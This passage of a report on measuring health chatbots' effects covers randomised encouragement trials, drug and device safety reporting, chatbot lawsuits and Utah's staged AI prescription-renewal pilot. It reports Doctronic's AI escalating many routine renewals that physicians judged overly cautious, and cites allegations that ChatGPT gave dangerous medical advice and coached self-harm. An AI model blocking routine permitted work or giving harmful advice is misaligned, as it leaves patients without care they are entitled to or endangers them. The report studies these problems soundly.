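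A few detailed accounts can help researchers choose which questions to ask. In *More than Decision Support*, Cao, Ji and colleagues (2026) had 25 patients keep diaries of their chatbot use for four weeks and then interviewed them. The patients used chatbots to prepare for appointments, understand medical terms, seek comfort and negotiate decisions with their doctors. A monitor that checks one reply at a time would miss most of this. But a study of 25 people with no comparison group can't show how often chatbots help or harm.

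Links to medical records largely solve the problem of participants who don't reply, because a hospital records an admission whether or not the patient answers emails. Researchers should ask for permission to use the records before they assign anyone to a group. If they ask afterwards, people who had a bad experience may refuse, and the groups will no longer be comparable. The records must also cover deaths and every hospital a participant might go to. A company would have to ask separately even if users had already connected their records to ChatGPT for better advice, because that doesn't give permission to use them for research.

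### Encouraging people at random

A company can make some people more likely to use a chatbot, even though it can't stop half of the public from using one. Suppose researchers enrol a million adults who allow them to check their hospital records. They choose half at random and send them a monthly reminder that they can ask a particular chatbot about symptoms. Over the year, 60% of those who get the reminders use the chatbot for this purpose, compared with 20% of the others. The emergency admission rate is 1.92% with the reminders and 2.00% without them.

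Comparing people who used the chatbot with people who didn't would be a mistake, because people who feel ill have more reason to use it. The invented rates in the table, for three kinds of people, would produce these totals.

| | Share of people | Admitted, without prompt | Admitted, with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the chatbot either way | 20% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Use it only if prompted | 40% | 1.8% | 1.6% |
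| Don't use it either way | 40% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| **Everyone** | **100%** | **2.00%** | **1.92%** |

Without the prompt, 3.0% of users are admitted but only 1.75% of non-users. The chatbot looks dangerous, although it reduced admissions among the people whose behaviour changed. Researchers can't tell which of the non-users would have responded to a prompt, but they don't need to. Chance decided who received it, so each kind of person should be about equally common in both halves. Only the middle group behaved differently, so the whole difference in admissions must come from them:

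(1.92% − 2.00%) ÷ (60% − 20%) = −0.08 ÷ 0.40 = −0.2 percentage points

There were 400 fewer admissions among the 200,000 extra people who used the chatbot, or 2 fewer per 1,000. Even with half a million people in each group, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.6 to 3.4 fewer per 1,000. A trial in which everyone did as assigned would need about a sixth as many people for the same precision.

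The calculation depends on several assumptions besides random assignment. The most doubtful is that the prompt affects admissions only by getting people to use the chatbot. A message that mentioned chest pain might send some people straight to hospital, and one that mentioned healthy habits might keep others out of it. If the message by itself lowered the overall admission rate by 0.04 points, half of the apparent benefit would not come from the chatbot. The error would be larger with a weaker prompt. If the prompt raised use by only 2 points, the same 0.04-point drop would produce a false benefit of 2 points.

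Researchers also have to assume that the prompt doesn't discourage anyone from using the chatbot. Some people might find the messages irritating and stop using it, and the formula would then mix the effect on them with the effect on everyone else. Researchers must also assume that one person's use doesn't change another person's outcome. This may not hold if people ask on behalf of relatives who are also in the study, or if the chatbot sends enough people to one hospital to lengthen the wait for others. Researchers must also detect admissions equally well in both groups, which is the main reason to use linked records instead of a survey in the app.

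The estimate applies only to people who used the chatbot because they were prompted to. Regular users may be sicker or better at describing symptoms, and the effect on them could be larger, smaller or harmful. The estimate also compares the chatbot with a mixture of whatever people would otherwise have done, such as searching the web, calling a doctor or waiting.

A fall in emergency admissions isn't necessarily good news either. The chatbot may have got people treated before they needed a hospital, or it may have persuaded some people with heart attacks to stay at home. Admissions would fall in both cases, so the researchers would also have to compare deaths.

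## Would existing safety reporting notice harm from a consumer chatbot?

Until companies link chatbot use to hospital and death records, most harm will be discovered only if someone suspects the chatbot and reports it. Regulators already collect such reports about drugs and medical devices. These reports have revealed serious harms that trials missed, but the system works best when doctors know which product a patient used and the law treats that product as medical.

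### How regulators find harm after a product goes on sale

The FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* gives the maker of a medical device 30 calendar days to report that the device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. If the problem needs immediate action, the company has five working days, according to RAPS's *Postmarket Requirements for Medical Devices*, a guide from a professional society for regulatory specialists. The company must also report a malfunction that would probably cause serious harm if it happened again. Hospitals and nursing homes must report deaths in which they suspect a device played a part, but doctors' offices don't have to. Patients and clinicians can report problems voluntarily. Drug companies have similar duties to device makers.

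The FDA receives more than two million device reports a year, according to its *Medical Device Reporting (MDR)*. Each report records a suspicion and rarely proves anything by itself. Analysts can't calculate how often events occur from the reports, because many events go unreported and the FDA often doesn't know how many people use a device. The FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* warns against using the reports even to follow a trend or compare two devices.

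Analysts can still search safety reports for unusual clusters. Suppose 8 of the 200 reports about one drug mention liver failure (4%), compared with 1% of reports about all other drugs. That fourfold difference is a reason to investigate, and analysts can calculate it without knowing how many people took the drug. But a news story about the drug and liver failure could produce the same pattern. The National Academies describe early work at the FDA to search device reports for such associations.

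Active monitoring can detect harm without anyone first suspecting it. The FDA's Sentinel system uses insurance and administrative data to look for safety problems with prescription drugs. Analysts can compare rates because these data cover both patients who were harmed and those who weren't. RAPS reports on a study whose researchers want a similar system for devices that would automatically collect data from several electronic sources.

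If the evidence is strong enough, a company can correct the product or take it off the market, and the FDA can order a device recall. A recall doesn't always mean people must stop using the device. A chatbot's developer could correct a fault for every user within a day, much faster than replacing a faulty implant, but only if the developer knew about the fault.

### Fifteen reports about a vaccine

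RotaShield was a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants. *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception* reports that it prevented 70% to 90% of severe cases in trials. A few of the vaccinated infants developed intussusception, a blockage in which one part of the bowel slides into the next. There were too few cases to rule out chance, and the researchers hadn't designed the trials to assess this risk. Officials were still concerned enough to list the blockage as a possible side effect and set up a search for it in the national vaccine reporting system.

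The FDA approved RotaShield, a rotavirus vaccine, on 31 August 1998. *The dichotomy of pathogens and allergens in vaccination approaches* recounts that by 7 July 1999 there were 15 reports of vaccinated infants with a bowel blockage called intussusception, and officials suspended vaccination. A national study then compared infants who had had the blockage with others who hadn't, and found a higher risk 3 to 14 days after vaccination. The manufacturer withdrew RotaShield that October. *Rotavirus Vaccines* puts the final estimate at one extra case for every 4,670 to 9,474 vaccinated infants. To check for the same harm, the makers of two later vaccines ran trials with more than 60,000 infants each, according to *Evaluation of the Intussusception Risk after Pentavalent Rotavirus Vaccination in Finnish Infants*.

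Fifteen reports were enough to raise the alarm partly because the blockage is rare. *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* gives a normal rate of 18 to 56 cases per 100,000 infants a year, or about 0.6 to 1.8 in any 12 days. The vaccine added about 10 cases per 100,000. If they all occurred from day 3 to day 14 after vaccination, an infant's risk in that period was roughly 6 to 18 times the normal level. It also helped that the blockage sends infants to hospital, that their medical records show when they had the vaccine, and that officials were already looking for a connection.

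If a chatbot mistook a heart attack for reflux, its role in the harm would be hard to notice. Heart attacks are common, many people delay seeking help even without consulting a chatbot, and medical records have no standard place to note the conversation. The company may have no duty to report the case.

### When does the law treat a chatbot as a medical device?

In the United States, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024) explains that the agency judges this intention from the maker's statements, the product's design and how the maker distributes it. By this test, the general language models behind chatbots usually aren't devices. But software that analyses a patient's details and gives that patient a diagnosis or treatment recommendation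 is a device that the FDA means to regulate.

The legal definition of a medical device excludes some software that supports medical decisions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), in the version of 29 January, sets out four conditions for this exclusion. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as an ECG. It must work from medical information such as symptoms and test results, make its recommendations to a health professional, and let that professional check the reasons for them. A consumer chatbot doesn't qualify for the exclusion because its user isn't a health professional. The guidance states that software making recommendations to patients or caregivers does "meet the definition of a device".

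Wellness products have a separate exemption. Under the FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), issued on 6 January, the agency doesn't examine whether low-risk products for a healthy lifestyle are devices, and it doesn't enforce the device rules for them, including the duty to report injuries. The exemption can cover a sleep tracker, or even a wristband that estimates blood pressure, if the maker offers it only for wellness. A product doesn't qualify if it refers to specific diseases, guides treatment or prompts the user to take a particular medical action. A chatbot that tells the 58-year-old man he may be having a heart attack and should call an ambulance doesn't qualify, because it refers to a specific disease and prompts a medical action.

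Neither exemption seems to fit a chatbot that answers questions about symptoms, but the FDA can decide not to enforce the rules for a device it considers low-risk. Two of its published examples of such devices are programs that tell people roughly what the man with chest pain wants to know. One turns a checklist of symptoms into a list of possible conditions, with advice on when to see a professional, and the other uses a questionnaire to recommend a type of health care facility.

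These examples describe checklists and questionnaires, while a chatbot can give almost any answer. The FDA acknowledged this problem in its 2024 paper. It normally wouldn't regulate a program that checks whether a herb and a drug interact, but it noted that a version built on generative AI might also recommend a different treatment. The FDA generally leaves software for patients unregulated only if it doesn't suggest specific treatments, so a chatbot that tells the man to take an antacid and go back to bed could be subject to regulation.

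In practice, the FDA has left general chatbots alone. Marty Makary, its commissioner at the time, told Fox Business in January 2026 that software "simply providing information" could do so without FDA regulation (*FDA commissioner says non-medical-grade wearable data exempt from regulation*). MeriTalk quotes him as saying of products like ChatGPT and Google, "we're not going to outrun that lion", though he also wanted to guard against major safety concerns. MedTech Dive, a trade publication, reports that commercial chatbots fall outside the FDA's purview and that the agency has not yet authorised any device that uses generative AI, although in August it asked for comments on how to regulate such devices.

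*Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (Quincy Martin and Alex Peile, Petrie-Flom Center, 2026) argues that ChatGPT Health is a device despite OpenAI's disclaimer. The FDA can consider how customers use a product as well as how its maker describes it, and OpenAI knows that people ask about symptoms. This is a strong argument that the product meets the definition of a device, especially given the FDA's own statement about software for patients, but a weaker one that the FDA must act, because the agency can recognise a product as a device and still not enforce the rules. The paper also treats the lack of barriers to misuse as evidence of what OpenAI intends, which a court might not accept.

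If software warns a doctor that a patient's test results suggest a heart attack, the FDA treats it as a device that needs oversight, because the doctor has little time to check the warning. The FDA does not currently oversee a chatbot that advises the same patient at home. If OpenAI learns of a death that its chatbot may have contributed to, the FDA does not currently hold it to the 30-day reporting deadline.

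Whether the European Union's Medical Device Regulation covers a product depends more heavily on the purpose the manufacturer states in its labels, instructions and advertising, so a general chatbot with no medical claims can fall outside it. The rules are stricter for software that it covers. If the software provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment, an independent body generally has to assess it before sale. The manufacturer then needs a plan for monitoring safety and must report serious incidents, usually within 15 days. The regulation has no counterpart to the list of symptom checkers that the FDA chooses not to regulate.

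The United Kingdom also starts from the manufacturer's stated purpose. Its medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, wrote in 2023 that a general-purpose language model is unlikely to be a medical device if its developer makes no medical claims, but that one developed or adapted for medical purposes probably is. So in all three places, people can ask a general chatbot about their symptoms, and its maker does not have to report harm as a device company would.

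### Five reports from a million conversations

Mandatory reporting would not solve the whole problem. Suppose a million people describe symptoms to a chatbot, 1,000 of them have an emergency, and the chatbot misses 100 of those emergencies. If someone reports 5% of the misses, the regulator gets five reports. The 5% is an assumption, but it seems reasonable because a 2006 review of 37 studies by Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir found that a median of 94% of harmful drug reactions went unreported.

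Suppose the company releases a better model that misses only 50 emergencies in the next million conversations. The regulator should expect two or three reports, but couldn't tell from one such comparison whether the new model was safer. If the model hadn't improved at all, there would still be about a 12% chance of two reports or fewer, and about a 25% chance of three or fewer. If it had improved, there would be about a 10% chance of five or more, which would suggest no improvement.

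The reporting rate can also change.

| | Missed emergencies | Share reported | Expected reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 100 | 5% | 5 |
| New model | 50 | 5% | 2.5 |
| New model, after a news story about missed emergencies | 50 | 10% | 5 |
| Old model, after people lose interest in reporting | 100 | 2.5% | 2.5 |

More data would rule out chance as an explanation, but not a change in reporting. With 100 million conversations, the regulator would expect 500 reports about the old model and 250 about the new one. Chance couldn't plausibly explain that difference, but a fall in the share of harm reported from 5% to 2.5% could explain all of it. ChatGPT has enough users to make random variation unimportant, so regulators most need to know what share of the harm people report.

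Reports also leave out the benefits. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 people would have ignored their emergencies without the chatbot, but only 100 did with it. The regulator would still receive five reports of harm and probably none from the people the chatbot helped. A regulator who acted on the reports alone might remove a product that was saving lives. The reports are useful for finding particular faults, though. Five similar accounts of missed asthma attacks would give the company a good reason to test the chatbot's answers about asthma.

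### When the advice leaves no mark

All of this assumes somebody connects the harm to the chatbot. If the man with chest pain reaches hospital seven hours later, an ECG and blood tests can show that he had a heart attack, but not why he waited. Unless he mentions the chatbot, his record will look like that of any other patient who came in late.

Harm is even harder to connect to a chatbot when it develops slowly. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (Doshi, 2026) cites research in which people who had received a medical all-clear delayed seeking help for serious disease by months or years. By the time of diagnosis, the patient may have used several versions of the model.

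Even a doctor who read a patient's conversation with a chatbot often couldn't tell whether it had delayed their care. Suppose 30% of people with heart attacks wait more than six hours for care without a chatbot, and 36% do with one. The chatbot would be delaying care for 6 in every 100 people, which is a serious harm. But 30 of the 36 who waited would have waited anyway, and nobody could identify the other six. By contrast, most of the bowel blockages soon after RotaShield vaccination were probably due to the vaccine, so a doctor who blamed it would usually have been right.

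Emergency departments could reduce the problem by asking every patient whether they consulted an AI before coming in, and recording the answer in a standard field. This would also count people who came because a chatbot told them to. But it would miss anyone who died at home, and researchers would still need a comparison group to work out what the chatbot changed.

### A poisoning and some audits

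For now, some of the clearest accounts of harm come from doctors who publish unusual cases. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger et al., 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had wanted to cut chloride out of his diet and, after consulting ChatGPT, had replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months. His blood bromide level was more than 200 times the upper limit of the normal range.

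A blood test confirmed the poisoning, but ChatGPT's part in it is less certain. The doctors knew about the chatbot only from the patient and never saw his conversation. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide and lacked a specific health warning. The answer the man received might have been similar, or it might have concerned another use of bromide, such as cleaning. OpenAI had moved to newer models by the time the case was published in August 2025. The case was also unusually easy to solve, because following bad advice rarely leaves an identifiable chemical in the blood.

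Independent audits are faster than incident reporting because no one has to be harmed first. The test in which ChatGPT Health underestimated asthma attacks began two days after OpenAI announced the product. Audits can also look for dangers that fact-checking would miss. Doshi gave six small, openly available models 200 real patient questions and had three other AI models judge how dangerous the answers would be if patients followed them. On the 50 questions for which physicians had listed the essential facts, an answer's danger rating was almost unrelated to how many of those facts it got wrong or left out.

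That is a useful warning for anyone who monitors only factual errors. But the AI judges agreed poorly on some kinds of danger, such as overconfident statements, and the small models aren't the products most people use. An audit also can't show whether anyone followed the dangerous answers.

### Lawsuits and subpoenas

Consumer protection law applies to a chatbot whether or not it is a medical device. On 1 June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) reports the state's allegation that the company marketed ChatGPT as safe although it gave users dangerous medical advice. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026), the Florida Attorney General's Office also accuses OpenAI of suppressing internal safety warnings. The suit came three and a half years after ChatGPT's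 release, whereas officials suspended the use of RotaShield after less than a year on the market.

On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI. Iowa's complaint alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to harm themselves or others (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). The states want courts to order changes to ChatGPT and award penalties and damages (Xinhua, 2026, *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*). OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and wants to work with states on industry-wide rules.

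These are allegations, as is the Florida man's claim that ChatGPT delayed care for the clot in his lung. A court could examine his messages and medical records and decide whether the advice contributed to his injury. The state suits are largely about whether OpenAI misled consumers about safety, and a state could win on that point without showing how many people the medical advice had harmed.

The cases could also end without a finding. In August, Meta ended a trial over teenagers' social media addiction by agreeing to pay $18 billion and strengthen child safety on Facebook and Instagram. A similar agreement with OpenAI might make ChatGPT safer, but researchers might learn little from it about missed heart attacks.

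Investigators, however, can demand documents that researchers can't get. ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI's impact on children and vulnerable users* reports that New York and California are leading a separate multistate investigation, and that New York has issued a subpoena covering OpenAI's handling of health data. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, opened an inquiry into chatbots' effects on children, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*.

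The FTC has since begun a broader investigation. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations, reportedly asking for documents about safety incidents and safeguards. An investigation isn't a finding that either company broke the law. But if the companies keep records of suspected injuries, the FTC may now be able to see some of the information a device manufacturer would have had to report within 30 days.

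## Can an AI earn independence in stages, as a doctor does?

Safety reports arrive only after an AI has had the chance to hurt someone. A regulator can reduce that risk by limiting what the AI may do at first and loosening the limits as evidence builds. Hospitals already do this with new doctors, and Utah is trying it with software.

In January 2026 Utah allowed the company Doctronic to use an AI to renew prescriptions that a licensed clinician had already written. *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Utah officials waived the requirement that a licensed professional make that decision, and that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene. Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that this meant "giving something that is not human a medical license".

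The AI can only renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs, for 30, 60 or 90 days. It asks about side effects, allergies and whether the drug still works, checks for interactions with other drugs, and passes complicated cases to a physician. It can't start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance.

### Utah's three phases

In the first phase, a physician has to authorise every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In the second, the company will check 10% of cases, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) describes this phase a little differently, with a clinician reviewing prescriptions soon after the AI issues them. In the third, the AI will renew prescriptions by itself and clinicians will check a random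 sample. The pilot was still in its first phase in August, seven months after it began.

Utah published results from the first five months in May. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two physicians considered renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. The AI escalated the remaining 28% of requests to a physician, and physicians judged 31% of those escalations overly cautious. These percentages give the following counts per 1,000 requests.

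| What the AI did | What the first physician thought | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | Agreed | 655 |
| Recommended renewal | Wanted more information | 65 |
| Escalated to a physician | Agreed | 193 |
| Escalated to a physician | Overly cautious | 87 |

Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small, but neither it nor TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the number of cases. The state should have that number, because the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires monthly counts of accepted and denied requests. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) describes a plan for physicians to review the AI's output for the first 250 patients. If the published results covered 250 requests, the 91% would be based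 on 180 recommended renewals, and the true rate could plausibly be from 86% to 94%.

The state has since begun an independent evaluation, but neither its findings nor any later results for Doctronic appear to be public. Utah has expanded the programme anyway. In October it launched new pilots with outside evaluators, covering prescription renewals, acne care and postpartum physical therapy (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). Two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have also signed on (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*).

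### What the company's own physicians can confirm

The agreement rates are useful evidence, because the physicians would presumably have objected more if the AI had often renewed drugs for people who reported serious side effects. The state also had Doctronic rate the risk in each disagreement on a published scale. About three months into the pilot, Doctronic had rated none of the reported cases higher than "minor-to-moderate", according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

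But a high agreement rate is easy to reach, because most renewal requests are routine. Going by the table, the physicians would have renewed 742 of every 1,000 prescriptions without further information, so a program that approved every request would have matched them 74% of the time. Doctronic's AI matched them in 848 of every 1,000, or 85%, which is a smaller improvement than the 91% figure implies.

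The 97% figure is even weaker evidence. The second physician saw only the cases in which the first had doubts, so the extra review could only raise the AI's score. If the second physician had also checked the 655 renewals the first had approved, and had doubts about 9% of them, both physicians would have approved only 83% of the renewals the AI recommended.

A bigger problem is that the physicians relied on information the AI had collected. The AI works from the patient's answers and a record of the drugs that pharmacies have dispensed. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists what such a record can leave out, including recent kidney tests, a pregnancy, and a hospital's decision to stop the drug. If the patient doesn't mention a pregnancy and the AI doesn't ask, the AI and the physician may agree and both be wrong. A senior doctor supervising a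 junior one can see the patient, while Doctronic's reviewers can ask for more information, but only if something in the notes gives them a reason to.

The state acknowledges in the memorandum that a full medical record matters most for long-term illness, which is what the pilot covers. It still recommended against making access to records compulsory, because pharmacists and telehealth doctors already renew many prescriptions without them and, by one estimate, 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. Instead, the state wants Doctronic to encourage patients to share their records or take a free telehealth appointment, and to note why they decline. It is fair to compare the pilot with the care patients would otherwise get, which for many is a hurried renewal or none, but that doesn't make the agreement rate any more informative.

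The physicians also work for Doctronic. The American College of Physicians (2026) warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's recommendation too readily. A stronger test would use outside physicians who had the full medical record and made their decisions before seeing the AI's.

The agreement rates also don't show whether patients stayed well. About three months into the pilot, the state had received no reports of serious harm, but a physician had authorised every renewal, so that record reflects both the AI and the physicians. Even if 250 patients had used the AI alone and none had come to harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 1 in 83, by the rule of three. Doctronic must report any harm it becomes aware of, but it may not hear of much. According to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), the renewal appears in the patient's medication history, but the patient's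 regular doctor gets no alert about it. A doctor who later finds kidney damage might not think to tell the company.

Doctronic's evidence from before the launch was also about agreement with physicians. The company said its AI's treatment plans matched physicians' in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases (Deseret News, 2026). Urgent care mostly concerns new complaints, so this result is weak evidence that the AI can judge whether someone should stay on a blood pressure drug for another three months.

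### How hard should it be to pass?

Utah set targets for a second company, Legion, whose AI renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians review the AI's first 250 decisions before the prescription goes out, and the target is more than 98% agreement. They review the next 1,000 afterwards, and the target rises to more than 99%. Doctronic's 91% would fall well short of the first target, and its 97% would narrowly miss it. The comparison is rough, because Legion handles fewer drugs and the companies may count agreement differently.

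A target that officials set in advance is harder to reinterpret than a general promise of "consistent safety". But with only 250 cases, an AI that falls short could still pass by luck. One with a true agreement rate of 97% would have about a 13% chance of passing Legion's first target. The target also counts every disagreement equally, so an AI that made four dangerous decisions would pass, while one that made ten harmless ones would fail.

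Rare mistakes become harder to find once physicians stop checking everything. Suppose one renewal in 1,000 is dangerous. In 10,000 renewals there would be about ten dangerous ones. Physicians who checked a random tenth of the renewals would see one dangerous one on average, but would have a 37% chance of seeing none. The company could improve the chance of catching one without extra work by checking riskier drugs more often and other drugs less often.

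The AI may also change between phases. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more of the requests it had escalated too cautiously. That could help patients, but the first phase tested the system before the change. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello of Stanford University has warned of "scope creep", in which a company makes large changes to an approved tool with less scrutiny than the original received.

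### The licensing board asks Utah to stop

On 20 April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The board had learned of the pilot only after the AI was in use. Its members argued that a clinician must reassess the patient at each renewal, and that people who keep renewing a drug without this check may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

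The state refused the next day. Officials said that a physician was reviewing every renewal, that medical experts had vetted the plan, and that the board's role is advisory. They invited the board to examine the results with them, and the two have since set up a joint working group. The American College of Physicians later urged the board to oppose any move to unsupervised renewals until independent evidence shows they are safe and effective.

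The state's answer addresses the first phase, but the physicians object mainly to the third. The board's complaint about consultation also had some merit. Doctronic's list of drugs included flecainide, one of the two drugs that increased deaths in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, even though experts had reviewed the list before the launch and removed several other drugs. After members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns in public, the state proposed in May to remove flecainide too. It also proposed that the AI ask about bleeding before each renewal of certain blood thinners, and that patients taking them see a physician after about 90 days.

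In the same memorandum, the state objected to Doctronic's terms of service, which said that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". The state wanted that clause deleted and the company's cap on damages lifted for renewal decisions. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides that officials later showed the board, lists changes to the terms and the removal of one drug.

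Doctronic's founders reply that "the status quo is the biggest risk", because an estimated 125,000 Americans die each year from not taking their medication (Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI prescribing*). That estimate covers every reason for missing a drug, including forgetfulness and side effects. Co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulties in getting a prescription, which include the price. Faster renewals could therefore prevent only a much smaller number of deaths. The pilot hasn't yet measured that number, and the state has left most measures of benefit to the later phases.

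### The FDA's two questions about risk

The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper from 18 August 2026, sets out a more general scheme for deciding how much evidence an AI needs. The agency describes the paper as neither draft nor final guidance, and leaves open whether it already has the legal authority to do what the paper discusses. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, thinks that the proposals for testing before sale fit existing procedures but that those for monitoring afterwards may need new powers. The law firm Covington writes in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that formal policy could take months or years.

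The FDA suggests placing each function of a device on a grid with two axes. The first is whether the software gives information, directs the user towards an action, acts under a clinician's supervision or acts alone. The second is how much harm a wrong output could cause if someone relied on it. Doctronic's AI would move along the first axis as it passed through Utah's phases, while its place on the second would depend on the drug.

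Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes the FDA's examples of how risk varies. Even when software only gives advice, the risk can be low, as with suggesting hydrocortisone for a poison ivy rash, or high, as with advising someone with chest pain whether to go to the emergency department. An AI that independently prescribed antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection would be lower-risk than one that independently ordered clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

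A chatbot's maker couldn't lower the risk rating just by choosing milder words. If the chatbot told the 58-year-old man that pain like his usually comes from reflux and settles overnight, it would in effect be advising him to go to bed, even without the word "should". Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) reports the FDA's point that adding "talk to your doctor" may not make such an answer less directive. The agency also wants to consider how a conversation develops, since one that begins with general facts about heartburn can end with an instruction. It would count needless trips to hospital as harm, as well as missed emergencies.

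All this applies only to software that the FDA treats as a medical device, which in practice doesn't include general chatbots. Covington points out that the paper doesn't settle which AI functions are devices, or how much evidence each part of the grid would require.

### Testing a chest-pain chatbot before release

The FDA is considering a "competency-based" approach to testing before sale that borrows from how doctors qualify. It would begin with benchmarks of safety, clinical skill and reliability. For chest pain, testers might measure how many messages the chatbot takes to recommend an ambulance, and whether it drops that advice when the patient insists it's only reflux. They would test the finished product, not just the underlying model.

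The next step, which the FDA calls clinical confirmation, checks whether the benchmark results hold up in real or realistic care. The agency lists five methods, and the table shows how each might work for chest pain.

| Method | What researchers might do | What they still wouldn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | Give the chatbot old messages from patients whose diagnoses are now known | What it would have learned from its own questions |
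| Shadow deployment | Run it on live calls to a nurse advice line and hide its advice | Whether callers would have followed the advice |
| Standardised patients | Have actors describe chest pain and mention sweating only if asked | How people with real pain would behave |
| Clinician adjudication | Have physicians judge its advice in real cases | Whether the physicians were right |
| Prospective study | Let patients use it and follow their health | How often rare harms occur, unless the study is very large |

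Shadow deployment is especially attractive because the AI and the nurse judge the same callers and nobody acts on the AI's advice. Suppose 400 callers turn out to have had heart attacks. The nurses failed to send 40 of them to hospital, and the AI would have missed 24. If both missed the same 14 people, the nurses alone missed 26 and the AI alone missed 10. Chance would rarely produce a difference that large. If researchers had instead randomly assigned half of the 400 to the nurses and half to the AI, they would have expected about 20 misses by the nurses and 12 by the AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

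Shadow deployment has drawbacks too. The nurse chooses the questions, so the AI can't ask whether the man is sweating. To avoid verification bias, researchers also have to find out what happened to callers whom the nurse told to stay at home. And because the AI's answers are hidden, researchers can't see how people would act on them. The Oxford experiment suggests that better advice doesn't always lead to better decisions. Shadow deployment could therefore support the claim that an AI is better than nurses or doctors at triage, but not that it improves people's decisions or health.

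The FDA doesn't think every device needs a prospective study. It also asks what an AI should be compared with, and suggests the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or "a median clinician in practice", according to Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026). Either might be a sensible standard for letting a product on to the market, but neither is suited to proving that the product is superhuman. An AI can't score better than a panel whose verdicts are treated as the correct answers, and an AI that matches the median clinician is no better than about half of clinicians.

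### Less proof before sale, more monitoring after

The paper's most contentious idea is that the FDA might accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a device if the company monitored it more closely once it was on the market. The company could repeat the benchmarks regularly, have independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and watch for a decline in performance. Other software could do some of this monitoring, though someone would have to test that software too.

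Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get medical software through FDA review, strongly supports the trade. It argues that a study done before sale covers only one version of a model and one group of patients, costs enough to bankrupt a small company, and can't reveal failures that appear only in wider use. The first and last points are sound, as the difficulty of running long trials on fast-changing models suggests.

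For a chatbot that people use at home, though, the proposed monitoring would mostly examine what it wrote. Repeating a benchmark won't reveal that the chatbot misses a kind of heart attack the benchmark leaves out. If the chatbot missed one emergency in every 10,000 conversations and clinicians reviewed a random 1,000 a month, they would see a missed emergency about once every ten months. They might not recognise it, because the conversation wouldn't show that the patient later died. The trade makes sense only if the company must also find out what happened to patients and the regulator can stop the product quickly. Lenz notes that the FDA has previously offered to accept post-sale data in this way but has been reluctant to do so in practice.

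The FDA is already trying something similar on a small scale. Its pilot programme, TEMPO (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes), lets companies sell products without prior authorisation while they collect data from real use. MedTech Dive reports that one participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent. The FDA will learn more if these companies have a comparison group, since many of Limbic's callers would probably feel better after a few weeks anyway.

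### What companies, doctors and patients want

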